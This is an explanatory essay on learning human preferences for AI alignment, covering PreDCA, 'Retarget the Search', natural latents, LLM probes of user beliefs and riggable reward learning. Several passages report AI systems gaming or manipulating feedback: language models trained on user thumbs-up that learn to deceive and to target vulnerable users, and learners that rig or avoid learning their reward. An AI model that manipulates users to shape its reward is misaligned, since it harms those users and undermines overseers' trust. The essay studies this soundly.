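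Ku wrote the program in setlX, a little-known language close to the notation of set theory. When Ku described it, about 42% of its procedures had automated tests, mostly covering easier procedures and simpler cases. A reader expected it to contain functions that nobody knows how to compute. Ku replied that the only uncomputable function measures the length of the shortest program, that an approximation could replace it, and that the rest would just take an absurd amount of time. The tests show that parts of the definition are consistent enough to execute, but nobody has been able to run the program on a brain to check whether it identifies the right preferences.

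### Identifying the user by a formula

In Vanessa Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance), the machine has to find the user in its own hypotheses about the universe, without being given a model of the user's brain. PreDCA treats a person as one of the computations that a physical universe runs, and it works out which computations those are using a theory that Kosoy and Appel developed in *Infra-Bayesian physicalism*.

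For each hypothesis, the machine looks for its own precursors, the agents who could have prevented it from existing. It discards any hypothesis in which a precursor seems hostile, because a clever machine might otherwise conclude that it lives in a simulation and start serving whoever runs the simulation. It then identifies the human precursors and pursues a combination of their utility functions.

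To recognise an agent, the machine needs a test, and Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes one. For any policy and any goal, find the shortest program that achieves the goal at least as well as the policy does, and subtract the length of the description of the goal and the agent's starting beliefs:

score = length of shortest equally good program − length of goal and beliefs.

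The policy's agency is the highest score that any goal gives it, and that goal is the natural candidate for what the agent wants.

Suppose somebody can find excellent cake in any city in the world, and no program shorter than 5,000 bits does as well. If the goal and the beliefs take 300 bits to describe, the score is 5,000 minus 300, or 4,700. The goal "do exactly what this person does" takes about as many bits to describe as the person's whole policy, so its score is close to zero, which rules out the fully rational pair. The goal of wanting nothing also scores about zero, because the shortest possible program achieves it equally well. If the goal were to avoid cake, a program that never moved would easily do better than the person.

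The formula therefore excludes all the degenerate explanations that Armstrong and Mindermann found, even though it has no access to labels inside the brain. It does this by counting only goals that a policy is good at achieving. Kosoy fixes this assumption in advance, and it suits some wants better than others. The habit of taking the front plate scores nothing, because a very short program can do that. A craving that sends somebody across the city at midnight could score well, even though the person wishes to be free of it. Kosoy's framework counts some of a person's inner computations as part of their policy, so the wish might count too, but nobody has worked out how this would work for a human.

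The test also has mathematical problems. Kosoy conjectured that if the same policy is ideal for two goals, the goals must be nearly equivalent. A reader asked whether a goal could be changed in situations that the best policy never reaches, and Kosoy agreed that this refutes the conjecture as stated, though other versions might still be true. Another reader noticed that a simple program that searches through all possible plans can be short and extremely effective, so a very powerful agent could get a low score. Kosoy already knew this and expects a realistic version to take computing time into account.

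The test also fits people awkwardly, because the formula should identify a goal clearly only when the agent is extremely good at pursuing it, and such an agent wouldn't need help. For an ordinary person, several goals may score almost equally well, and Kosoy suggested choosing among them arbitrarily or cautiously. Kosoy answers the objection that people aren't really agents with utility functions by comparing it to the sun's centre of mass. Nobody can say precisely which particles belong to the sun, so it has no exact centre of mass, but astronomers still use the idea successfully. Kosoy considers the approximation appropriate for questions about what an AI *should* do, because asking them already presupposes people with values.

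### From PreDCA to superimitation

In Kosoy's later version, Physicalist Superimitation (since renamed Computational Superimitation), the machine infers what one user is trying to achieve and then pursues it much more effectively than the user can. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes the machine starting up in a room with its user, who sees everything it prints while it watches the user through a camera. This creates a short causal loop that the machine shares with nobody else, and the user is defined as the agent at the other end of it. The machine discards any hypothesis that contains no such agent or more than one.

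The machine infers the user's goal only from the time before the machine could influence them. It gains nothing by making the cake-eater easier to please, because it serves the goal the cake-eater had earlier. Carroll and colleagues' example of Derek, who hated being a poet, shows the risk in any such rule. That risk depends largely on whether the inferred goal includes the user's wish to be able to change their mind.

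Kosoy listed four stages for the work: an informal model, a rigorous toy model with unrealistic assumptions, a more realistic model and an implementation. In 2023 it was at the first stage. The theory also had a technical restriction that forced the machine to ignore a user's wish to prevent certain computations, such as simulations of suffering. Kosoy later reported a proposed solution, and an article in April 2025 described a version of the theory without the restriction.

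### Where the agendas stood by 2026

Armstrong's full procedure never became a working system. His later research concentrated on the step that Dai had questioned, how a learner should extend a concept beyond its training examples. If every smiling face in the training data has a red bar and every frowning face a blue one, a network could learn to sort by expression or by colour. Testing it on a frowning face with a red bar shows which it has learned. This problem is more tractable than assembling a person's utility function, and solving it would also help other approaches, as Armstrong had hoped the parts of his agenda would.

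Ku followed the MetaEthical.AI code with a more readable summary and a recorded talk. Faster computers would not make the program practical to run, because it assumes unlimited computing power and a perfect causal model of a brain. It can still serve as a precise statement of one theory of value, and Ku invites people who disagree with a component to replace that component with their own.

Kosoy's programme has remained the most active of the three, though most of the work has been on its foundations. Kosoy has published work on a form of online learning in which the learner may give several answers at once, and has recorded a lecture series for new researchers. Articles that build on or refer to the programme were still appearing in spring 2026. One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* thought its open problems would suit automated alignment researchers, who will need someone to give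 them problems to solve.

Kosoy hopes that people will eventually build superintelligent AI on some descendant of superimitation. A critic objected that very few people understand its assumptions well enough to question them, and hopes that Kosoy's group won't decide on its own that the assumptions are correct. Kosoy replied that the theory would first have to be far more developed, and that the group would check its assumptions against other sciences and on scaled-down models. Kosoy also supports a global moratorium that would bind the group. But if there is no moratorium and unaligned superintelligence is about to emerge elsewhere, the group doesn't promise to wait for an academic consensus.

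## Can the idea of a person who wants things be found inside a trained model?

Armstrong, Ku and Kosoy each define what it means to want something before the machine has learned anything. A mixed design instead lets the learner build its world model from whatever concepts help it predict. The designers supply only a criterion for deciding which of those concepts stand for the person and for what the person wants.

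Wentworth proposed a design of this kind in 2022 under the name "Retarget the Search". As *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* explains, it rests on two assumptions. The first is that a trained model will contain a concept that would make a good goal, such as human values or what the user intends. The second is that the model will contain a general-purpose search process, which takes in a goal and returns a plan, and which works for many different goals. If both hold, developers with good interpretability tools can align the model in three steps:

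1. Find the concept that matches the goal they have in mind.
2. Find the search process.
3. Rewrite the search process's goal so that it points at the concept.

Suppose a company trains a kitchen robot by scoring it on how often people thank it. The robot learns which dessert its owner wants, because that helps it predict thanks, and it learns to plan how to get thanked. The developers would find the parts of the robot that do these two things and set the planner's goal to "the owner gets the dessert they want". The robot would still know how to open fridges and slice cake.

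Wentworth's main argument for the plan is that it removes the inner alignment problem, the risk that a system trained on one goal ends up pursuing another. The developers set the goal directly rather than hoping training instils it. They still have to choose the right goal, and Wentworth wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous. The target might also stop working when the model's concepts change.

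In practice, step 1 would probably be more like writing a description in the model's own vocabulary than picking a concept from a list. Wentworth guesses that "user intention" will be easier to express in that vocabulary than "human values". Developers would also have to repeat the whole procedure during training, because a capable system with the wrong goal could otherwise appear before they run it.

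### What natural latents guarantee

The first assumption is a form of Wentworth's argument that learners with limited computing power will share many high-level concepts. Wentworth and Lorell (2025) give a mathematical version of part of that argument in *Natural Latents*. They ask when one learner can be certain that another learner's concepts contain its own. They call a concept a latent, which is a variable, such as the cake-eater's Δ, that a learner doesn't observe but uses to explain what it does observe.

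Suppose a person writes one shopping list on Monday and another on Thursday. Each list names their current favourite dessert, W, and one other item that depends only on what ran out that day. W then meets two conditions:

- **Redundancy:** either list alone is enough to work out W.
- **Mediation:** for anyone who knows W, one list gives no further information about the other.

A latent that meets both conditions is a natural latent. A second learner might predict the lists equally well but explain them with its own latent, Λ. Λ can be strange, mixing dessert with the weather for example, as long as it satisfies mediation, meaning that it accounts for everything the two lists have in common.

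Λ must then determine W. Suppose that some value of Λ left cake and fruit equally likely. By mediation the lists would be independent given that value, so the chance of cake on Monday's list and fruit on Thursday's would be

1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4.

But this never happens, because both lists have the same favourite. Each value of Λ must therefore correspond to a single value of W, so a rule for translating Λ into W exists, however alien Λ looks.

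Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse, that a concept satisfying mediation but not redundancy isn't guaranteed to translate. The second learner might use Monday's list itself as its latent, and a concept that Monday's list doesn't determine can't be recovered from it.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately, and the theorem allows for this. Wentworth and Lorell use the example of a coin of unknown bias, and the same reasoning applies to a person whose rate of taking cake could be anything from 0 to 100%. If we observe this person over two batches of 1,000 evenings, the dessert they take more often will nearly always be the same in both. Seeing one batch leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about which dessert is more frequent in the other, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. By the theorem, any learner whose latent makes the two batches independent can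 then recover the more frequent dessert with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty.

This example also shows that the theorem guarantees little about wants. If the cake is always at the front of the fridge, each batch of evenings reveals only βΔ + b, the sum of preference and habit. The guarantee covers only that sum, so a second learner may have nothing that corresponds to the preference alone.

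The cake-eater's preference might also show in what they order in restaurants, where no plate is nearer, and in what they ask for on their birthday. If it shows up separately in enough places, it becomes redundant and the theorem applies. Even then, Armstrong and Mindermann's result leaves open whether the variable these places share should be called a want.

Natural latents don't always exist. When one does, the theorem can't be used to locate it in a network or to work out how complicated the translation is. The theorem also assumes that both learners make the same predictions, so it doesn't apply to a learner that predicts people better than its designers can.

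### Several concepts could pass for a want

To search for the concept of what a person wants, developers need to know what sort of thing they are looking for. Sotala argues that no satisfactory definition of human values exists, and that the standard concept of preference isn't enough. Drawing on research on emotion and reinforcement learning, Sotala instead treats values as mental representations with a positive or negative feeling attached. The feeling encodes how much reward the brain expects. On this view, the cake-eater's want is the positive feeling attached to the thought of cake on a particular evening. Armstrong would instead look for comparisons between imagined situations, and Kosoy would look for a goal that the person is good at achieving. A trained model could contain a concept close to each of these.

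A trained model will certainly need concepts for what people say, what they choose and what they approve of, because all of these help with prediction. They usually match what a person wants, but not always. For example, a guest might not want any of the dry cake a friend has baked, but still say it's delicious, take a second slice when offered and later tell the friend that the dessert was perfect.

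Developers usually look for a concept with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from a network's activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Suppose they record 1,000 dinners, ask each guest what they wanted, and use the answers as labels. If 50 guests politely misstate what they wanted, a probe that finds "what this person will say" matches all 1,000 labels, while a probe that finds "what this person wants" matches only 950, so developers who choose the higher-scoring probe choose the wrong concept. If they discard the 50 polite guests, both probes match every remaining label and get the same score. Only dinners where the developers already know that a guest wanted something other than what they said can favour the right concept.

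Researchers have had a similar problem with truth. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers that predict from a language model's activations whether a statement is true. Later work showed that such classifiers can fail even on negated sentences, which suggests that they had learned a feature that only correlates with truth in the training data. Truth is an easier case than wanting because researchers can write as many true and false sentences as they like.

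A model may also have no ready-made concept that fits. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* considers developers who want at least one human to stay alive, but whose model has concepts for "feathers" and "two-legged" and none for "human". They write "featherless biped", but a plucked chicken meets that condition. They add "and not a chicken", but can't be sure they have excluded everything else that isn't human. The description has to be longer when the model doesn't share our concepts. "What the cake-eater wants" might similarly become "what they choose, except from habit, except to be polite", with no obvious end to the exceptions.

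Some critics doubt that a trained model would contain the right concept at all, because ideas about value may depend on the mind that holds them, and Yudkowsky has a similar doubt. A commenter on Wentworth's annual progress report, *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025), argues that "love" and "humor" may be natural concepts for humans but less so for an AI. The commenter adds that connecting these concepts to a machine's goals wouldn't be enough, because the way our values develop as we learn and reflect also depends on how our minds work. Developers would have to aim the machine at something like what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and the commenter doubts that a model would have a simple concept of that.

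The reply to Yudkowsky, that a machine can learn such concepts as facts about humans, also applies here and has the same weakness in unfamiliar cases. Wentworth's narrower target avoids some of the difficulty, because a machine can carry out a person's request for dessert without knowing what that person would value after a century of reflection.

*The Plan − 2025 Update* acknowledges that much of the theory is missing. It divides the work into two parts. The first is to start from the physical world and work out which summaries suit which systems, as temperature suits a gas. Natural latents belong to this part. They help to show what information a high-level description must carry, but not how a learner will store that information or what laws relate the high-level variables to one another. The second part is to start from trained networks and work out how patterns in the data end up inside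 them. Step 1 of "Retarget the Search" depends on this second part, which the update calls wide open. In 2025 Wentworth and Lorell shifted their main effort from natural latents to looking for the next result of similar importance.

Another commenter thinks the project is too hopeful. They compare asking for the formula for good concepts to asking for the formula for a strong economy, because a great many separate ideas go into both. The first commenter also complains that natural latents lump together different things, such as a particular tree and the general idea of a tree. This distinction matters for people too, because a machine that serves the cake-eater needs both the general idea of wanting and a way to apply it to that person.

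### A world model that people can read

Finding a concept would be easier if the learner stored its knowledge in a form people could read. Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) aims to produce a world model of that kind, with no agent attached. The main idea is to compress a large and varied body of data by searching for the shortest program that reproduces it, measuring length in a language people understand, such as Python.

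A short program stores information shared by many parts of the data only once, as a higher-level variable, and refers back to it. Ruthenis expects the result to be a hierarchy of concepts in which each step is simple given the steps before it. The upper levels may use an unfamiliar language, but the program would have to define that language in Python first, and the shortest definition should also proceed in small steps. A neural network would be a long definition, because each parameter would add to the length. A reader could start at any point, trace the definitions back to plain Python, and then work forward again. Ruthenis compares the effort to understanding a huge codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

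The agenda divides the work into three problems, and progress on them is uneven:

| Problem | Status in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Learning a high-level variable from many samples of the low-level ones | Well-developed theory |
| Recognising a familiar structure when it appears in different data | An idea, not yet formalised |
| Cutting raw data into samples that share a structure | Barely started |

Ruthenis's optimistic guess was three to five years. He also recognises that a model powerful enough to be useful might be dangerous, either because it contains simulated agents or because the process that compresses the data becomes an agent itself.

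Ruthenis argues that a readable world model is possible because people have one. We understand a company, for example, by breaking it down into departments and employees, without ever having to hold all of it in mind at once. Ruthenis concedes in a footnote that some parts of our world models may be open only to intuition. Our understanding of each other could well be one of those parts, since Armstrong thinks it rests on instincts that we can't easily explain.

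Compression also has the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann found with simplicity. If the cake is always in front of the cake-eater, the shortest program that reproduces the cake-eater's evenings needs to store only the sum βΔ + b, not the two separate terms. Readers who could see exactly what the model contained might still not find a want in it. Ruthenis hopes the world model would supply knowledge, such as how to interpret neural networks or raise human intelligence, that would help people solve alignment by other means, and doesn't plan to search it for wants.

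### Is there a search to retarget?

The second assumption of "Retarget the Search" drew the sharpest criticism. Rohin Shah, who led the work on learning people's biases instead of assuming them, objected in the comments on *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* that a retargetable search is a very specific guess about how intelligence works. Search also wastes computation. A model that can perform 10¹⁵ operations can't compare 10¹⁰⁰ plans. It might compare ten or a million, but then most of the intelligence lies in whatever proposed those plans, so changing the rule for choosing among them might achieve little.

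Wentworth replied that search doesn't have to mean trying everything. To find a way through a maze, a program can ignore the walls and measure the straight-line distance to the exit, then use that distance to decide which paths to try first. This shortcut depends on the maze but works for any exit. *What's General-Purpose Search* breaks a route from Los Angeles to Seattle into smaller problems, such as getting to Sacramento, which the same search method can solve. A trained model that solves varied problems this way must already accept new goals all the time, and developers would need to set only the outermost one.

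Shah accepted that a learned program could be built like that, but still expected real systems to be tuned to the tasks they were trained on, with search in a minor role. Another commenter gave the example of the chess program Stockfish, which searches but gets much of its strength from rules of thumb about which positions win. If developers changed its goal to ending up with as many pawns as possible, those rules would be useless and its tables of solved endgames would need recomputing. A retargeted system might therefore work but still lose to rivals that kept their original goals. A further reply was that the most dangerous systems will be those that handle unfamiliar tasks well, and these can't depend too heavily on specialised rules.

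Shah also objected on practical grounds that "Retarget the Search" gains nothing from interpretability tools until they are good enough to find both the concept and the search. Other safety methods benefit even from weak tools. If two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, for instance, one can use them to point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens.

Participants in a discussion below *The Plan − 2025 Update* tested the idea on humans. One argued that a mind's values are spread messily across habits, principles and drives that make sense only together, so there is no single place to write in a new goal. Another answered that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and that the resulting plans aren't much worse than their usual ones. An edit that kept a mind doing this exercise permanently would redirect a great deal of planning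 ability.

The first participant agreed that this might work for ten minutes, but argued that someone edited to work on one hard mathematics problem, alone on an island for 50 years, would eventually ask why they were working on it. Removing their ability to ask such questions would probably ruin their mathematics too, because solving a hard problem takes the same open-ended questioning. After several hours of thought, the participant became somewhat more optimistic about well-defined research problems, but not about human values.

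Experiments on small game-playing agents support both sides. *Searching for Goals* studied a network of about 5 million parameters that had played a billion steps of Craftax, a two-dimensional game in which players gather resources, make tools and fight monsters. The researchers trained probes to read the agent's current goal from its activations. The probes were accurate, but so were probes that saw only the agent's raw view of the game, because the view usually makes the best next goal obvious. Adding the probes' directions to the activations (steering) didn't make the agent pursue other goals. So the goals could be decoded from the activations, but the experiments didn't show that the agent used a representation of them.

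Changing the network's parameters worked much better. The researchers trained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as points only for killing cows, and then moved the parameters that had changed most into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million parameters made the original agent perform about as well as the retrained copy over 1,000 episodes of the same game. They suspect that these parameters strengthen reflexes for particular goals. They found no single place in the network where any goal could be inserted, and they installed only goals that they had already trained a copy to pursue.

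Other agents come closer to Wentworth's picture. *Searching for Goals* describes a maze-solving agent, studied by Mini and colleagues in 2023, that represented a feature imperfectly correlated with its real goal. Changing that representation altered where the agent went. The paper also describes an agent that plans by searching both forward from its current position and backward from the goal. No one built this search into the agent, so trained networks can learn to search. But retargeting is infeasible in the game this agent plays, so the agent doesn't show whether people could redirect such a search to a goal they chose.

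### Pictures of people inside language models

Those agents all had their own goals but no people to model. Language models do have to predict people, and since 2024 researchers have looked inside them for representations of people's beliefs, desires and traits.

A high probe score is weak evidence by itself, because the answer may already be plain from the input. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing each score with a floor, which is what simple features of the input can predict, and a ceiling, which is what the full input can predict:

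share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Suppose a probe for wanting cake scores 0.6. If the words alone score 0.5 and the highest possible score from the full input is 0.9, the probe has recovered a quarter of what a model could add. If the words alone score 0 and the highest possible score is 0.7, it has recovered 86%.

Garg used this test to re-examine four influential studies of language models. One had concluded that a model keeps track of the pieces in a game of Othello, and another that models represent traits of their users, such as age or education. The other two concerned geographic locations and whether statements are true. When Garg used what can be predicted from the input's wording alone as the baseline, some of these conclusions held up, but the wording largely accounted for others.

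Steering gives better evidence, because it tests whether the model uses what the probe found. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment on two models of about 7 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B. The researchers gave them stories in which a character holds a false belief. For example, the cake-eater might leave a cake in the fridge and not see a flatmate move it to the oven. Probes could read the character's belief separately from the model's own representation of the facts. Steering along the probes' directions changed the models' performance, even on tasks the probes had not been trained on, which shows that the models were using what the probes had found.

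*Agentic Large Language Models* also reviews later work, which found that models represent the true state of affairs steadily, but that their representation of another person's belief is fragile and shifts with irrelevant changes to the prompt. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) notes that passing a false-belief test doesn't require a concept of belief. Anyone who has learned the mechanistic rule that people look for things where they last saw them can pass it.

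Similar work now covers models that process images as well as text. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) used probes to find beliefs in such models, but tested steering on only one of its datasets. To read desires and intentions, *CoSToM* (2026) takes the activations of a model that has read a dialogue, inserts them into a second copy of the model, and asks that copy what one of the speakers believes or wants.

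Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, studied what three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters believe about their users. Each model read a conversation and answered multiple-choice questions about 13 attributes of the user, including income, education and whether the user seeks the truth or only confirmation. The researchers then learned a way to compress the model's activations into 128 numbers. Adding these numbers to a second copy of the model, which hadn't seen the conversation, made it give the same answers. The numbers capture what the model believes about the user, which may be false.

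In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the 128 numbers switched the model's answer about a chosen attribute 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change. The edits also changed free-form replies, such as which film the model recommended, so the model uses this representation of its user. But the attributes aren't fully separate in the representation, since editing one changed the model's answers about the others 37% of the time.

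The way researchers introduce the user turned out to matter a great deal. Holmov and colleagues trained one set of probes on messages that began with an explicit cue about the user, and another on natural conversations, then tested both kinds on both sorts of data. For Llama-3.1-8B, on a score where 1 is perfect, the results were:

| Probes trained on | Tested on explicit cues | Tested on natural conversations |
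|---|---|---|
| Explicit cues | 0.99 | 0.43 |
| Natural conversations | 0.72 | 0.70 |

An explicit cue reveals the answer, so the first set of probes could score well by recognising wording. A developer who saw only the 0.99 score would think the probes had found the concept.

Holmov and colleagues also found that the three models' representations of users are arranged in partly similar ways. They computed a single rotation that lines up one model's 128 numbers with another's, and used it to transfer beliefs between models that disagreed about a user. The receiving model's belief changed to the transferred one in 53% to 54% of cases, compared with 30% for a random rotation. Wentworth's theory predicts this kind of agreement, but the result is modest evidence for the theory, because language models learn from similar human writing and may have picked up the same habits of description.

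*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) comes closest to finding a representation of wants. In its experiment, someone shares something they made, such as a birdhouse, and wants the model either to recognise the achievement or to evaluate the work. Both versions of the message end with the same sentence and differ only in the one before it. In six models from four families, a probe identified the sender's wish with 100% accuracy on phrasings it hadn't seen, while a classifier that counted words scored 48%, no better than chance. When the wish was only implied, for example by mentioning that the birdhouse was a present for the sender's mother, the probe scored 87% to 95% and the word-count classifier scored 65%.

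This is good evidence that the models infer something about what the sender wants, but it is less clear how well this holds in other settings. When Kwon trained a probe on warm messages and tested it on neutral ones, its accuracy fell to between 63% and 83%. If the models had a single stable concept of what the sender wants, accuracy should have fallen less when the tone changed.

The models also didn't always act on what they represented. When the sender wanted recognition, a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters gave it without unrequested feedback only 65% of the time. Three of the six models behaved like this. Steering raised the Qwen model's figure to 98%, but only after Kwon searched for a suitable direction. At the layer where the probe worked best, the average difference between the two kinds of message failed to steer the model, and amplifying it tended to produce more unwanted feedback.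 A developer who finds where a want is easiest to read may therefore not have found what controls behaviour.

At the strength needed for 98%, the steered model could offer praise even to someone who had explicitly asked for criticism. Steering had given the model a fixed belief that this person wants recognition, and the model acted on it whatever the person asked for. "Retarget the Search" is harder because it has to leave the model free to revise its belief about what the person wants, and make its planner aim at whatever the model currently believes they want.

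## What happens when the built-in human model and the learner's best predictions disagree?

A machine can keep its designers' model of a person and still learn to predict that person better by other means. Suppose a kitchen assistant uses the cake formula, with β = 1 and no habit term, to estimate Δ, how much more the cake-eater wants cake than fruit. It also has a predictor that may use any information that improves its predictions. The formula has no term for advertisements, but the predictor has learned that showing one for cake on the kitchen screen before dinner raises the share of evenings with cake from 73% to 95%.

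The assistant now has an agent-level model that predicts the person poorly and a mechanistic model that predicts them well. It needs the agent-level model to determine its goals and the mechanistic model to predict the effects of its actions.

### Cake belongs to the person's world

Steiner argued in 2019 that a machine can't take Dennett's intentional stance towards the person alone, because the stance spreads to everything the person wants. Steiner relates this to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that a thing makes possible for somebody. To most people a door affords opening and locking, while an experienced thief sees ways to get around it. To the cake-eater, a cake affords eating, sharing with a guest or hiding until the weekend.

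*The AI is the model* makes the same point using "umwelt", a biologist's word for the world as one kind of animal experiences it. A tick's umwelt consists largely of things to climb and warm mammals, which it recognises by smell and temperature. A machine would have to model a person's whole umwelt, as well as the person, to understand what they want.

The agent-level model must also affect what the machine does. An assistant might describe the cake-eater's wishes perfectly when asked, but plan dinner using only the predictor. Designers could make it plan entirely inside the agent-level model, but then it would fail to predict that advertisements work, along with many other things. It plans much better if it takes its goals from the agent-level model and its forecasts from the predictor, but it can then exploit any difference between the two.

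### Where does the person end?

An assistance game assumes that an agent produced the actions the machine observes, but the rest of the universe also helped produce them. Steiner warns that a learner that can model only part of the universe as an agent may not choose a part that corresponds to a human being.

Suppose the cake-eater has a flatmate who always takes fruit, and the assistant's camera records only which dessert leaves the fridge. If the flatmate accounts for a third of the records, the overall share of cake is two thirds of 73%, or about 49%. The formula then gives a Δ of about −0.05, which describes someone with almost no preference between cake and fruit, unlike either flatmate.

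The learner can also draw the agent's boundary to include the advertiser. The person and the campaign together pursue cake quite reliably, so a learner that treats them as one agent will infer a strong desire for cake and help satisfy it, in effect working for the campaign. If the assistant stocks the fridge, its own decisions about what goes in front also become part of the process, and it learns partly about itself. Better prediction won't necessarily correct any of these mistakes, because a person plus their surroundings is often easier to predict than the person alone.

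### An estimate that the machine can move

With the advertisement on the screen every evening, the formula has to explain a rate of 95%. The only thing it can adjust is Δ, so its estimate rises from 1 to

ln(0.95 / 0.05) ≈ 2.9.

The predictor can see this coming. To work out how, suppose the assistant starts with even odds between Δ = 1 and Δ = 2.9. By the formula, the chance of cake tonight is halfway between 73% and 95%, which is 84%. If the person takes cake, the chance that Δ is 2.9 rises to 56.5%, and if they take fruit it falls to 15.6%. The average of these is

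0.84 × 0.565 + 0.16 × 0.156 = 0.50,

exactly where it started. The same is true of any consistent Bayesian reasoner that is estimating a fixed quantity. If it expected its estimate to rise, it should have raised the estimate already.

But the predictor gives different chances for the same evening. With the advertisement, it expects the chance that Δ is 2.9 to become, on average,

0.95 × 0.565 + 0.05 × 0.156 = 0.545,

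and without the advertisement

0.73 × 0.565 + 0.27 × 0.156 = 0.455.

The assistant can choose which way its opinion of the person will shift, even if the advertisement doesn't change what the person wants.

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) calls a learning process riggable when the reward function the agent expects to learn depends on the agent's actions. In the paper's example, a child will adopt whichever career a parent recommends, and banking is worth 10 points while medicine is worth 1. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask. The child would ask the mother even if asking her lost a point with either career, because 9 is still more than 1.

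A riggable learner may also avoid learning. In one simulation, the agent knew that both parents would say "doctor", so it asked neither of them, stayed undecided and pursued the banker's money. It scored 4.9 by its own measure, but −0.1 by the reward function it would have learned from its parents. An assistant that expects the cake-eater to answer "less cake, please" has a similar reason not to ask.

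An agent can still manipulate its learning process even if it can't change the expected result. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent gets a reward if its own side wins. Before the toss, it can arrange to be rewarded if its opponent wins instead. White and black are each still rewarded half the time, so the process isn't riggable, but the agent will do this because losing is easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition. A learning process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent can discover but not change.

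The cake formula as written meets this condition because it treats Δ as a fixed fact about the person. But the assistant violates the condition by choosing its actions with a predictor that disagrees with the formula.

Whether the learner gains by advertising depends on how the designers score it. Suppose it re-estimates Δ each month from the previous month's choices, counting fruit as 0 and cake as Δ. Its monthly score is the average value of the desserts the person eats. A year-long advertising campaign causes 3 points of annoyance in the first month, and then the person stops noticing it.

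| Estimate used to value the desserts | Year's score without the campaign | Year's score with the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| The current one each month | 8.8 | 28.7 |
| The one at the end of the year | 8.8 | 30.6 |
| The one from before the campaign | 8.8 | 8.4 |

Using the earlier estimate throughout removes the gain from changing the estimate, but not the gain from getting the person to eat more cake. If the campaign annoyed them by only 2 points, it would score 9.4 and the assistant would run it. That might be welcome if the person really prefers cake, and harmful if they prefer fruit but eat cake out of habit. An assistant that looks only one month ahead would compare 0.7 with −2.1 and leave the screen blank.

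Whether the assistant advertises can also depend on which dessert the designers count as 0. The formula recovers only the difference between the desserts, so they could instead count cake as 0 and fruit as −Δ, and the person's choices would be the same. An assistant that uses the current estimate would then score −3.2 without the campaign and −4.7 with it, so it would have no reason to advertise.

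If the advertisement changes what the person wants, 2.9 may be the right answer. A consistent reasoner can predict that a want will change, but not which way its estimate of a fixed want will move. The designers then have to decide which moment's preferences count.

A system can find this kind of influence by trial and error, without a separate predictor. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models to get positive feedback from simulated users. This training treats a thumbs-up as evidence that the user got what they wanted. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify and target them while treating the others properly, so a check on average behaviour could easily miss the problem. Because the users were simulated, the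 experiments don't show how often real products would learn this.

### When a goal loses the concepts that define it

An assistant might also replace the concepts its designers used to write its goal. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis. Soares's diamond-making machine has one when it learns nuclear physics and can no longer find carbon in its world model. An agent must then repair its goal before it can plan.

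One way out is to define the goal by the agent's own inputs, such as a reward signal, because a new theory of the world doesn't change them. De Blanc rejects this, since designers care about the world and an agent may learn to manipulate the signal. His method instead translates each new state into a set of old states with probabilities, and values the new state at the average value of those old states:

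new value of x = Σ (probability that x corresponds to old state y) × (old value of y).

To find the translation, a program searches for two mappings, one in each direction, that let each model stand in for the other as accurately as possible. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates back, the answer should nearly match the new model's prediction. The two models' predictions of what the agent will see should also match.

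De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best of ten searches matched each end of the old corridor with the same end of the new one, and split the middle of the five positions almost evenly between the old corridor's two middle positions. The right end kept a value of 1 and every other position got 0, which is what most people would expect.

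The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see when it has reached its goal. A kitchen assistant can't see whether a fruit-lover takes the front plate from habit or to avoid reaching to the back of the fridge, since both explanations predict the same choices. If the old model contains both kinds of person and the translation swaps them, every prediction stays the same, so de Blanc's measure gives the swapped and unswapped translations the same score. He requires the translation to depend only on the structure of the models, not on how their states are labeled. Here the two motives differ only in their labels, so nothing in the method ensures that the translation preserves the difference.

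De Blanc presents the method as a first attempt. It covers only models with a finite number of states, assumes that the agent's sensors and possible actions stay the same, and requires too much computation for large models.

A badly distorted goal may be safer than one that survives with small errors, because people can often notice bizarre behaviour and intervene. Small errors are harder to catch. The assistant might serve sensible dinners for years and go wrong only when somebody offers it a new kind of food.

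Forbidding the learner to discard its old concepts prevents the crisis, but the learner then has to describe whatever it discovers in the old terms, which is why it records the effect of an advertisement as a liking for cake with a value of 2.9.

The replacement concept may also match the person only while the person is present. Suppose designers train the assistant to predict whether the cake-eater will approve of each dinner. At the table, the person's approval coincides with the sound of the word "lovely" near the microphone and with an entry in the log. A learner that models the world as atoms or quantum fields could get every training example right by tracking any of the three. Then the person goes away for a month, and the assistant has to decide what they would approve of. If it has been tracking vibrations in the air above the table, its prediction no longer concerns anyone's approval,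 although a capable planner could still produce the right vibrations.

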